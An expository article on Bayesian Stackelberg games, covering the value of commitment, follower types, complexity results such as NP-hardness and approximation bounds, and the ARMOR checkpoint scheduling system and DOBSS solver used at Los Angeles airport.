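# Bayesian Stackelberg games: committing to a strategy against a follower of unknown type, with one leader and with several

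## Commitment, hidden types and measures of difficulty

A Stackelberg game models a situation in which one player, the *leader*, moves first and another, the *follower*, sees that move before responding. It is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm in a two-firm market gains if it can fix its output before its rival does. Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals Service later adopted software that treats the security force as the leader and a would-be attacker as the follower, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) describe in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*.

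The leader can commit to a single action, but more often announces a *mixed* strategy, a probability distribution over actions. Whatever strategy the leader announces is the *commitment*. A police commander might place a checkpoint on the northern road on 60 per cent of mornings and on the southern road on the others. An attacker who watches for a few months learns the percentages, but still does not know where the checkpoint will be tomorrow. According to Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, this is a Stackelberg game only if the leader cannot go back on the commitment and the follower sees it before acting.

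The commander probably does not know who is watching. One attacker may care most about casualties and another about publicity, so they would pick different targets against the same schedule. Game theorists model this uncertainty with *types*. A player's type is private information that determines the player's payoffs or beliefs, and it is drawn at random from a probability distribution that everyone knows. John Harsanyi introduced types in the late 1960s to analyse games in which players do not know one another's payoffs.

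In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader commits to one strategy without knowing the follower's type. Each type of follower then plays its best response, and the leader's payoff is averaged over the types, weighted by their probabilities. The *Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium* is the commitment with the highest average.

### What commitment is worth: a two-by-two game

Suppose for now that there is only one type of follower. The leader chooses between Up and Down, and the follower between Left and Right. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff, and the second is the follower's.

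| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Up gives the leader one more than Down in either column, so the leader plays Up. The follower can work this out and plays Left, which gives it 1 against Up, while Right gives it 0. The leader ends up with 2. Left is the follower's *best response* to Up, meaning a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others do. Up is also the leader's best response to Left, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, a profile of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

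If the leader commits to Down, the follower's best response becomes Right, and the leader gets 3. The leader is better off committing to Down even though Down gives a lower payoff than Up in both columns. This works only because the commitment is binding. If the leader only promised to play Down, it would switch to Up once the follower had chosen Right, for a payoff of 4, and a follower who foresaw the switch would choose Left.

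The leader can do better still by mixing. Suppose the leader commits to Up with probability *p*. Left then pays the follower *p* and Right pays 1 − *p*, so the follower goes Right as long as *p* is below 1/2. The leader meanwhile collects 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is 3 + *p*. At *p* = 0.49 that comes to 3.49. At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and if the follower still goes Right the leader gets 3.5, the most that any commitment can bring in this game. (Conitzer works through the same game with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs.)

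That last step relies on a *tie-breaking rule*, an assumption about what an indifferent follower does. With one leader, theorists usually break ties in the leader's favour. If the follower went Left at the tie instead, the leader would get 1.5 there. The leader could still get arbitrarily close to 3.5 by committing to 0.499 or 0.4999, but there would be no optimal commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues defend the favourable rule by arguing that the leader can generally shift the probabilities a little so that the follower strictly prefers the desired action, and that the assumption only makes the optimum well defined.

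The benefit of mixing depends on the follower seeing the probabilities but not the draw. If the leader tossed the coin in public, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average 2.5, which is less than a plain commitment to Down brings. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) likewise write in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that mixed commitment suits settings where followers can observe the leader's long-run frequencies but not the choice made on the day.

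An action's *best-response region* for a given follower type is the set of commitments to which that type responds with that action. Here the region for Right runs from *p* = 0 to 1/2 and the region for Left from 1/2 to 1. The leader's payoff rises through the first region to 3.5 at the border, then drops to 1.5 just beyond it, so the best commitment is at the border. The best commitment is typically at a border, which makes uncertainty about the follower troublesome because another type would switch actions at a different value of *p*.

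An optimal mixed commitment gives the leader at least as much as any Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower will then choose whichever best response the leader likes most. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version that also covers ties not broken in the leader's favour. It shows that the set of payoffs the leader may receive is at least as favourable as the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the optimal mixed commitment gives the leader exactly the Nash payoff. Being forced to commit to a single action can hurt the leader, since a player who has to announce Rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose.

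### Computing the best commitment against a known type

When the leader knows the follower's type, a computer can quickly find the best commitment using a method that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. The method uses *linear programs*, which are problems of maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Standard algorithms solve even large linear programs in reasonable time.

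The trick is to take the follower's actions one at a time. Fix an action *b* and look only at commitments to which *b* is a best response. Write *x*(*a*) for the probability the leader puts on action *a*, and *L* and *F* for the leader's and the follower's payoffs. The program, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* sets it out, is then:

maximise Σₐ *x*(*a*) · *L*(*a*, *b*)

subject to Σₐ *x*(*a*) · [*F*(*a*, *b*) − *F*(*a*, *c*)] ≥ 0 for every follower action *c*,

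where the probabilities *x*(*a*) are non-negative and sum to 1. The constraints say that the follower does at least as well with *b* as with any alternative *c*. Some programs may have no solution, because no commitment makes that action a best response. The leader solves one program for each follower action and keeps the commitment with the highest value.

The two-by-two game has two programs, one for each follower action. For Right, the leader maximises 3 + *p* subject to 1 − *p* ≥ *p*, which gives *p* = 1/2 and a payoff of 3.5. For Left, the leader maximises 1 + *p* subject to *p* ≥ 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1 and a payoff of 2. The leader therefore commits to *p* = 1/2.

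The 2006 method is fast because it searches each best-response region separately, which avoids the jumps in the leader's payoff between regions. Within a region the follower's response stays the same, so the leader's payoff is a linear function of the probabilities, and the region's borders are linear too. One linear program can therefore find the best commitment in each region, so a follower with ten actions requires ten linear programs. By contrast, a grid search over whole percentages for a leader with ten actions would have to check about 4.3 trillion commitments and might still miss the optimum.

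The method does require the follower's payoffs, because the leader cannot write down the constraints without them. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the follower, by contrast, can respond well without knowing the leader's preferences, because it sees the commitment. When the leader is unsure of the follower's type, each type has its own set of regions. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in the same 2006 work that finding the best commitment is then NP-hard, a term explained below.

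### Equilibrium with private information

A *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* extends Nash equilibrium to players who have types. Each player's strategy specifies what to do for each of that player's types, and each of these choices is optimal in expectation over the other players' types.

Suppose that half of all followers in the two-by-two game have the payoffs shown in the table, and the other half, the stubborn type, get 1 from Right and 0 from Left whatever the leader does. Up is still better for the leader in both columns, so in the equilibrium without commitment the leader plays Up, the ordinary type plays Left and the stubborn type plays Right. The leader's expected payoff is 3, the average of 2 and 4.

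A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium is one player's optimum, given that the other will respond, so despite its name it need not be an equilibrium in this sense. With a single type, the leader's best commitment was to play Up half the time. Against a follower who goes Right, the leader would earn more by always playing Up, and only the commitment prevents this.

Because exact equilibria can be hard to compute, researchers often use an *ε-equilibrium*, a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. If the leader plays Up 99 per cent of the time and the follower goes Left, the leader could gain 0.01 by always playing Up and the follower could gain nothing by deviating, so this is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01.

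In a *multi-leader game*, several leaders commit simultaneously and then one or more followers respond. The leaders' commitments must form an equilibrium, in which each leader's commitment is a best response to the others', given how the followers will react. A leader, alone or among others, may also offer a *menu* of commitments from which the follower picks one, so that the choice reveals something about the follower's type. Insurers do this when they sell one policy with a high premium and a small excess alongside another with a low premium and a large excess. Customers who expect to claim tend to choose the first.

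### NP-hard, PPAD-hard and Σ₂ᵖ-hard

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or its cube. For many problems the obvious algorithms take exponential time, which makes even moderately large cases impractical to solve on the fastest machine. Researchers usually cannot prove with present techniques that no efficient algorithm exists, but they can often prove that an efficient algorithm for the problem would yield one for every problem in some class C. The problem is then called "C-hard", and "C-complete" if it also belongs to C.

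The best-known class is NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as all of these. One example is deciding whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium in which the players' payoffs add up to more than a given amount. No fast general algorithm for an NP-hard problem is believed to exist. This belief rests on the conjecture that P, the class of problems with efficient algorithms, differs from NP. Nobody had proved the conjecture by late November 2026, as Maier (2026) noted in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, although a close algebraic relative, Valiant's conjecture that VP differs from VNP, had just been proved. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

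PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem is, roughly, to find a dead end in a set of rooms, other than the starting room. Each room has at most one door in and at most one door out, and the starting room has only a door out. The path from there can never loop back on itself, so it must end at another dead end. A short computer program names the next and previous room for any given room, but the number of rooms is exponential, and no known method is fundamentally quicker than searching. A *PPAD-hard* problem is at least as hard as this one, or equivalently, at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

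The standard example is finding any one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved PPAD-complete in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains that finding an ε-equilibrium is still PPAD-complete even when ε shrinks only in proportion to one over a polynomial in the number of actions. If ε stays fixed as the game grows, an algorithm can find one in about *n* to the power log *n* steps for *n* actions, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. With three or more players, Roughgarden notes, finding an exact equilibrium appears to be strictly harder than any problem in PPAD.

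A *Σ₂ᵖ-hard* problem (read "sigma-two-p") is at least as hard as every problem of the form "is there an *x* such that for all *y* a certain condition holds?". One example is whether, given a logical formula whose yes-or-no variables are split into two groups, one can set the first group so that the formula is true however the second is set. Even a correct *x* is hard to check, because the condition must hold for every possible *y*, so complexity theorists believe such problems are harder than those in NP.

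PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence that a problem is difficult than NP-hardness. If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would be easy too, but a fast algorithm for PPAD is not known to make NP-hard problems easy. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, concedes that PPAD results carry less weight for this reason, and also because researchers have found thousands of NP-complete problems and only a handful of PPAD-complete ones. He also gives Nimrod Megiddo's argument that finding a Nash equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, one could turn any logical formula into a game whose every equilibrium revealed whether some assignment satisfies the formula. An equilibrium would then be a short, quickly checkable proof that an unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable, and almost no complexity theorist expects such proofs to exist for all unsatisfiable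 formulas.

The complexity label also depends on which question one asks about equilibria. In a finite two-player game with mixed strategies, *finding* an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. *Checking* a proposed one is easy, since it only requires computing each action's payoff against the other player's strategy and seeing whether any action does better than the proposed strategy. *Deciding whether one exists* is trivial, because John Nash proved that one always does. Small changes to the question can change these answers. Finding an equilibrium that gives one player at least a given payoff is NP-hard. If the players are restricted to single actions, an equilibrium may not exist, as in rock-paper-scissors. With several leaders, an equilibrium may fail to exist even in mixed strategies, and checking one can be hard, because confirming that a leader has no better commitment may require solving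 that leader's whole Bayesian Stackelberg problem.

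## One leader and a follower of two possible types

One extra follower type is enough to change the leader's problem. Take the two-by-two game of the previous section and call its follower type A. Type A gets 1 from Left against Up, 1 from Right against Down and 0 otherwise, so it goes Right as long as the leader plays Up with probability at most 1/2. Now add a type B with these payoffs:

| Type B's payoff | Left | Right |
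|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1/3 |

Like type A, type B does best by going Left against Up and Right against Down, but it gains only a third as much as type A from going Right against Down. The leader's payoffs are the same against either type.

### The definition

Suppose the leader has *m* actions and the follower has *n* actions and *K* possible types, with type θ occurring with probability μ(θ). Write *L*(*a*, *b*) for the leader's payoff and *F*_θ(*a*, *b*) for the payoff of type θ when the leader plays *a* and the follower plays *b*. The leader first announces a commitment *x*, which puts probability *x*(*a*) on each action *a*. Chance then draws the type, which only the follower learns. The follower plays *b*_θ(*x*), the action *b* that maximises Σₐ *x*(*a*) · *F*_θ(*a*, *b*), and if several actions tie it picks the one that the leader likes best. Finally the leader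 draws its own action from *x*. On average the leader receives

*U*(*x*) = Σ_θ μ(θ) Σₐ *x*(*a*) · *L*(*a*, *b*_θ(*x*)).

A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment *x* that maximizes *U*(*x*). *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem this way. Some models also let *L* depend directly on the type, which would add a subscript to the formula and change little else.

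Only the leader needs the probabilities μ. The follower knows its own type and has seen *x*, so it simply maximises its own payoff and never gains by randomising.

### Solving the two-type game by hand

Let *p* be the probability of Up and α the probability that the follower is type A. Against type B, Left pays *p* and Right pays (1 − *p*)/3, so type B goes Right only if *p* is at most 1/4. The two thresholds, 1/4 and 1/2, cut the leader's choices into three ranges. The leader gets 3 + *p* from any type that goes Right and 1 + *p* from any type that goes Left, which gives:

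| Probability of Up | Type A | Type B | Leader's expected payoff | Best point in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | Right | Right | 3 + *p* | 3.25 at *p* = 1/4 |
| above 1/4, up to 1/2 | Right | Left | 1 + 2α + *p* | 1.5 + 2α at *p* = 1/2 |
| above 1/2 | Left | Left | 1 + *p* | 2 at *p* = 1 |

The range above 1/2 is never worth choosing. The leader therefore compares 3.25 with 1.5 + 2α, which are equal when α is 7/8. If type A is rarer than that, the leader commits to Up a quarter of the time and both types go Right. If type A is more common, the leader commits to Up half the time and accepts that type B will go Left. If the leader could not commit, the leader would play Up, both types would go Left, and the leader would get 2.

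The leader's payoff is piecewise linear in *p*. It rises within each range, but drops by 2(1 − α) just above 1/4, where type B switches to Left, and by 2α just above 1/2, where type A does. If the two types are equally likely, committing to 0.24 instead of 0.25 lowers the payoff from 3.25 to 3.24, while committing to 0.26 lowers it to 2.26. A leader who is slightly unsure of type B's threshold should therefore choose *p* slightly below her estimate of it.

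The best commitment also jumps, from 1/4 to 1/2, as α passes 7/8. The leader's optimal payoff changes continuously, so a leader who is slightly wrong about α loses little. For example, a leader who believes α is 0.9 when it is 0.85 will commit to 1/2 and get 3.2, which is 0.05 less than the best possible.

Replacing the two types with one average follower and using the method for a known type can give the leader a worse commitment, because no actual follower has the average payoffs and each type switches at its own threshold. With equal numbers of each type, the average follower gets 1 from Left against Up and 2/3 from Right against Down, so it plays Right up to *p* = 0.4. If the leader commits to 0.4, every follower of type B plays Left, and the leader gets 2.4 instead of the 3.25 available at *p* = 1/4.

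A leader who could learn the follower's type before committing would play *p* = 1/2 against type A and *p* = 1/4 against type B, for an average payoff of 3.25 + 0.25α. The gap between this and the payoff from the best single commitment is the leader's loss from not knowing the type. It is largest at α = 7/8, where it is about 0.22, and zero when the leader is certain of either type.

### Ties matter more with several types

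Korzhyk and colleagues' defence of favourable tie-breaking holds in the game above, since a leader who commits to just under 1/4 or just under 1/2 gets almost the full payoff. But with several types, a small shift that leads one type to respond as the leader wants may lead another type to stop doing so.

Type C, which replaces type B here, has the opposite preferences to type A. It gets 1 from Left against Down, 1 from Right against Up and 0 otherwise. Type C goes Right when *p* is at least 1/2, and type A goes Right when *p* is at most 1/2. At 1/2 both are indifferent, and if both break ties in the leader's favour the leader gets 3.5. On either side of 1/2 one type goes Left. With equal numbers of the two types, the leader then gets 2 + *p*, which is at most 3, at *p* = 1. The extra half-point at 1/2 depends on the tie-breaking rule, and the leader cannot recover it by shifting *p* slightly.

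Bollini and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some optimal commitment belongs to a set of commitments with positive volume on which each type's response stays the same. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, consider favourable ties unlikely in real applications. They give an exact algorithm for followers who break ties against the leader, in games with many followers that are equivalent to a game with one follower of unknown type. In the simplest case of this equivalence, a leader who faces one follower drawn from *K* types has the same problem as a leader who faces *K* followers at once, each responding only to the leader, and who weights its payoff from each follower by the probability of the corresponding type.

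### Regions, profiles and linear programs

The hand calculation generalises. A *response profile* assigns one action to every type, such as "A goes Right, B goes Left". For every type to respond with its action in a given profile, the leader's commitment must satisfy the constraints of the 2006 method for all types θ at once, using each type's payoffs *F*_θ and its assigned action *b*_θ.

With *K* types there are *K*(*n* − 1) such constraints. Each one keeps the commitments on one side of a flat boundary, so the commitments that satisfy all of them form a *polytope*, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. This polytope is the overlap of the types' best-response regions. Within it each type's response is fixed, so the leader's expected payoff is the weighted sum Σ_θ μ(θ) Σₐ *x*(*a*) · *L*(*a*, *b*_θ), which is linear in *x*. A single linear program finds the best commitment for that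 profile, and the leader keeps the best result over all profiles.

Each type can respond in *n* ways, so *K* types give *n*^*K* profiles. This is manageable for a fixed number of types. With ten actions per type, two types need 100 linear programs and three need 1,000. Twenty types would need 10²⁰, which is too many to solve in practice.

Many profiles never occur, however. The two-type game has four profiles but only three ranges, because "A goes Left, B goes Right" would need *p* to be at least 1/2 and at most 1/4. The number of profiles that can occur depends on how many actions the leader has. If the leader has two actions, its commitments form a line segment, and each type can change its response at most *n* − 1 times along the segment, so there are at most *K*(*n* − 1) + 1 ranges. For 20 types with two actions each, that is 21 ranges, out of 1,048,576 profiles. With three leader actions,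 the commitments form a triangle, each type's response changes across one line, and 20 lines cut a triangle into at most 211 pieces. With 21 leader actions, all 1,048,576 profiles can occur.

*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the general bound. With *K* types and *n* follower actions, each type contributes one flat boundary for each pair of its actions, so there are fewer than *Kn*² boundaries. These cut an *m*-dimensional space, where *m* is the number of leader actions, into at most on the order of (*Kn*²)^*m* pieces. For fixed *m*, this bound grows only polynomially with the number of types. It stays polynomial with several followers, provided no follower's payoff depends on what the other followers do.

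An algorithm also has to find the non-empty pieces without checking all the profiles. Personnat and colleagues start from any commitment and record how each type responds to it. They change one type's response at a time and use a linear program to check whether any commitment produces the altered profile. If one does, they add that profile to the list and repeat from there. Since neighbouring pieces share boundaries, the search reaches every non-empty piece.

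A Bayesian Stackelberg problem is therefore tractable when either the number of types or the number of leader actions is fixed, but difficult when both grow.

### Why the general problem is NP-hard

Three years after Conitzer and Sandholm's proof of NP-hardness, *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, gave a short reduction that proves the same result and also shows how far any fast algorithm must fall short of the optimum. A *reduction* turns each instance of a problem already known to be hard into a game, so that solving the game also solves the original instance.

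A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. An *independent set* is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Finding the largest independent set in a graph is NP-hard.

Take any graph with *K* vertices. For each vertex *v*, create one leader action and one follower type, both also labelled *v*, and make all the types equally likely. The follower has two actions, In and Out. The leader gets 1 if the follower plays In and 0 if it plays Out, whatever the leader itself does, so the leader simply wants as many types as possible to play In. The payoffs of type *v* are:

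| Type *v*'s payoff | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays *v*** | *K* | 1 |
| **Leader plays a neighbour of *v*** | 0 | 1 + *K*² |
| **Leader plays any other vertex** | 0 | 1 |

The action In is attractive to type *v* when the leader often plays *v*, and Out is very attractive when the leader plays a neighbour of *v*, meaning a vertex that shares an edge with *v*. Type *v* plays In only if *K* · *x*(*v*) ≥ 1 + *K*² · (total probability on *v*'s neighbours).

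Suppose first that the graph has an independent set of *k* vertices. The leader can commit to playing each vertex in the set with probability 1/*k*. A type in the set then gets *K*/*k* from In, which is at least 1, and exactly 1 from Out, because the leader never plays any of its neighbours. Ties are broken in the leader's favour, so all *k* types play In and the leader gets at least *k*/*K*.

Suppose that some commitment leads *k* types to play In. The leader must put probability at least 1/*K* on each of these types' vertices, since otherwise In would give that type less than 1. If two of these vertices were neighbours, Out would give each of their types at least 1 + *K*² · (1/*K*) = 1 + *K*. In never gives more than *K*, so neither type would play In, a contradiction. The *k* vertices therefore form an independent set.

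The leader's best payoff therefore equals the size of the largest independent set divided by *K*. An efficient algorithm for the best commitment would find the largest independent set in any graph, so P would equal NP.

One small example is a graph with three vertices in a row, joined by edges 1–2 and 2–3. Its largest independent set is {1, 3}. If the leader commits to vertices 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each, types 1 and 3 each get 1.5 from In and 1 from Out, so they play In. Type 2 gets 0 from In and 10 from Out, so it plays Out. The leader's payoff is 2/3. For types 1 and 2 both to play In, the leader would have to put probability at least 1/3 on vertex 1, but then type 2 would get at least 4 from Out and at most 3 from In.

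The reduction produces games in which the follower has two actions, all types are equally likely, and the leader's payoff depends only on the follower's action. The difficulty arises entirely because the types' demands on the commitment can conflict in many ways.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

When an optimal commitment is too hard to compute, one can still look for a commitment guaranteed to earn some fraction of the optimal payoff. This guarantee only makes sense if the leader's payoffs are never negative, which the results below assume.

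A crude method guarantees the leader at least 1/*K* of the optimal payoff. For each of the *K* types, the leader uses the 2006 method to find the best commitment against that type alone, then calculates that commitment's average payoff against the whole population. The leader keeps the commitment with the highest average. Let *V*_θ be the most that the leader can get from type θ alone. No commitment can get more than *V*_θ from any type θ, so the optimum is at most the sum of the *K* terms μ(θ)*V*_θ. The commitment made for type θ gives the leader at least μ(θ)*V*_θ on average, since the other types contribute zero or more. The method therefore does at least as well as the largest term, which is at least 1/*K* of the sum.

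The crude method can do that badly. In the independent-set game for a graph with no edges, the leader could put probability 1/*K* on each vertex, and every type would play In, giving the leader 1. A leader who considers only type *v* may instead always play *v*, which is also optimal against that type alone. All the other types then play Out, and the leader gets 1/*K*.

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more unless P equals NP. Letchford and colleagues proved this for a guarantee of 1/*K*^(1−ε) of the optimum, for any constant ε above zero, even with two follower actions. The proof uses the same reduction. Given any commitment, one can identify the types that play In, and these form an independent set of matching size. A commitment within a given factor of the optimum would therefore yield an independent set within the same factor of the largest. David Zuckerman had already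 shown that approximating the largest independent set to within *K*^(1−ε) is NP-hard.

With 1,000 types, the crude method guarantees one part in 1,000. Setting ε = 0.1 would raise the guarantee to about one part in 500, but no efficient algorithm can achieve that kind of guarantee for games of every size. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, therefore calls the crude guarantee tight unless P equals NP.

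In *Generalized Principal-Agency*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2024) proved that guaranteeing 1/*K*^(1−ε) of the optimum is also NP-hard for a more flexible leader, who asks the follower for its type and commits to a separate mixed strategy for each answer, chosen so that no type gains by lying. Their proof again reduces from the independent set problem, this time with three follower actions, and they note that the same factor applies to a leader with a single commitment.

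These theorems rule out a fast method with a good guarantee for all games, but an exact algorithm may still be quick on the games a particular leader faces. Letchford and colleagues see their negative results as some justification for algorithms that take exponential time in the worst case, such as those that solve mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### A leader without probabilities

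So far the leader has known how likely each type is. A leader who has no such estimate might choose the commitment with the highest payoff against its least favourable type. In the game with types A and B, this leader commits to *p* = 1/4, which gives 3.25 against either type, whereas *p* = 1/2 gives 3.5 against type A but only 1.5 against type B.

This version is even harder in general. Letchford and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimum, even when the follower has only four actions. Their proof starts from *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause names three conditions, such as "*x*₁ is true" or "*x*₂ is false", and is satisfied when at least one of them holds.

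For a formula with *n* variables, the leader has two actions per variable, one for "true" and one for "false". The follower has one type for each variable and one for each clause. One of the follower's actions gives the leader 0, and the rest give the leader 1. A variable's type picks the action that gives the leader 0 if the leader puts a total probability of more than 1/*n* on that variable's two actions. A clause's type picks it unless the leader puts a probability of at least 1/*n* on one of the three actions that would make the clause true.

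If the leader satisfies every variable's type, it cannot put 1/*n* on both "true" and "false" for the same variable, so the actions with probability 1/*n* describe a consistent assignment. If it also satisfies the clause types, this assignment satisfies the formula. The leader can thus guarantee 1 if the formula has a solution, and otherwise every commitment earns 0 against some type. Any algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the optimum would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. The crude method fails here because a commitment made for one type may earn nothing against another, and only the leader's payoff against the worst type now counts.

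A leader may also know only a range for each of the follower's payoffs. Suppose the leader gets 1 from Up and Right or from Down and Left, and 0 otherwise, while the follower gets between 1 and 2 from Up and Left, between 1 and 2 from Down and Right, and 0 otherwise. If the leader plays Up less than a third of the time, the follower will choose Right, and if it plays Up more than two-thirds of the time, the follower will choose Left. In both cases the leader gets less than 1/3. In between, the follower could choose either, and the leader gets its best guarantee, 1/2, by playing Up half the time.

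Letchford and colleagues proved that finding the best guarantee in games of this kind is NP-hard, but did not determine whether a fast algorithm could come close to it. They did show that when several of the follower's payoffs depend on the same unknown quantity, no fast algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimum unless P equals NP. The same is true when the follower's type comes from a finite list with no probabilities attached.

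## Airport checkpoints and exact algorithms

Bayesian Stackelberg games are NP-hard in general, but the one the police faced at Los Angeles International Airport was small enough to solve exactly. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to place vehicle checkpoints, and in November they began using it for patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and moved it through a repeating sequence of roads. An attacker who worked out the sequence could predict where the checkpoint would be.

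### The game at the airport

The police are the leader, and each of their actions is a set of roads on which to put checkpoints. The follower is an attacker who picks one road or decides not to attack. With two checkpoints and three roads A, B and C, the police have three actions: A and B, A and C, or B and C. If road C leads to little of value, the best commitment might give these pairs probabilities of 70, 15 and 15 per cent, and ARMOR would then draw a pair at random for each time slot.

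In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues give smugglers, criminals and terrorists as examples of follower types, which differ in their aims, money and skill. For example, the police might think there is a 20 per cent chance that they face a well-financed attacker and an 80 per cent chance that they face an amateur.

The payoffs depend on the attacker's type, the damage an attack by a given road could do, and the chance that a checkpoint there catches the attacker, which falls as traffic gets heavier. The game is not zero-sum, because even an attacker who is caught may gain from the publicity. The researchers estimated the payoffs by questioning security experts. Their largest game, for the dog patrols, had 784 police actions and eight attacker actions, one for each of seven terminals and one for no attack. The police wanted it to include four attacker types.

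Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, and ARMOR warns them when this conflicts with the optimal probabilities. Taylor and colleagues report that in practice officers did not change the schedules.

### Did it work?

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform ones, which give every action the same probability. In their model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher score than six teams on a uniform one (1.37 against −1.47 on the Friday of the test week). The researchers used the same expert estimates of the payoffs to compute the schedule and to score it, so an optimal schedule could not have scored lower than a uniform one with the same number of teams. It could have scored lower with half as many, so the result is evidence in ARMOR's favour, but the size of the gap is only as reliable as the estimates.

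Taylor and colleagues also describe laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers played the attacker in a game about pirates guarding treasure. ARMOR's method beat uniform randomisation in every condition, whether the volunteers saw the defence strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. These experiments are better evidence because real people chose the targets, although the volunteers were not terrorists.

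At the airport, police found firearms in seven stops in January 2009, including 16 handguns in one vehicle. Pita and colleagues concede that the finds do not prove the schedule was responsible, because nobody ran a controlled experiment. The police budget had also grown, which let officers staff several checkpoints at once, and nobody can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred.

### The Harsanyi transformation

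The 2006 method for a known type can also solve a game with several types if the *Harsanyi transformation* first combines the types into a single follower. Each of this follower's actions is a whole response profile, and the follower's payoff is the average of the types' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

This follower can choose a profile that names a different action for each type, so the best profile combines the types' best responses. The transformed game therefore has the same optimal commitment as the original. By contrast, the "average follower" of the two-type game had to choose one action for both types, which left the leader with a payoff of 2.4 instead of 3.25.

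The drawback is that the new follower can have many actions. For the dog patrols it has 8⁴, or 4,096, and the 2006 method has to solve a linear program for each one. On a week of airport data, Pita and colleagues found that this method could solve games with two follower types within their 20-minute limit, but not with three.

### DOBSS: one choice per type

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) introduced DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), the solver used in ARMOR. DOBSS avoids the Harsanyi transformation by searching over the leader's commitment and the follower types' responses in one mixed-integer program.

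For each type θ and follower action *b*, let *q*_θ(*b*) be 1 if the type responds with *b* and 0 otherwise. These variables form one binary vector per type. Let *v*_θ be the type's best achievable payoff, and let *M* be a large constant. Here the leader's payoff *L*_θ may also depend on the type. The problem is then:

maximise Σ_θ μ(θ) Σₐ Σ_b *x*(*a*) · *q*_θ(*b*) · *L*_θ(*a*, *b*)

subject to 0 ≤ *v*_θ − Σₐ *x*(*a*) · *F*_θ(*a*, *b*) ≤ (1 − *q*_θ(*b*)) · *M* for every θ and *b*,

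where the probabilities *x*(*a*) are non-negative and sum to 1, and exactly one *q*_θ(*b*) equals 1 for each type.

The constraint with *M*, known as a *big-M constraint*, makes each type choose a best response. Its left half requires *v*_θ to be at least the type's payoff from any action. For the chosen action, *q*_θ(*b*) is 1 and the right-hand side is 0, so *v*_θ must equal the payoff from that action. The chosen action is therefore at least as good as all the others. For an action not chosen, the right-hand side is *M*, which is large enough that the right half has no effect.

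When the leader in the two-type game plays Up a quarter of the time, type A gets 1/4 from Left and 3/4 from Right. Selecting Left would require *v* to equal 1/4, but the constraint for Right requires *v* to be at least 3/4, so the program can only select Right.

The objective is still a problem, because it multiplies two unknowns, *x*(*a*) and *q*_θ(*b*), and is therefore quadratic. DOBSS replaces each product with a single variable *z*_θ(*a*, *b*), the probability that the leader plays *a* while type θ responds with *b*. This gives a linear objective:

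maximise Σ_θ μ(θ) Σₐ Σ_b *L*_θ(*a*, *b*) · *z*_θ(*a*, *b*)

subject to, for every type θ,

Σₐ Σ_b *z*_θ(*a*, *b*) = 1,

Σₐ *z*_θ(*a*, *b*) ≥ *q*_θ(*b*) for every *b*,

Σ_b *z*_θ(*a*, *b*) = Σ_b *z*₁(*a*, *b*) for every *a*,

together with the big-M constraints, in which Σ_b *z*_θ(*a*, *b*) now stands for *x*(*a*). The *z* variables are non-negative, and each type still has exactly one *q*_θ(*b*) equal to 1.

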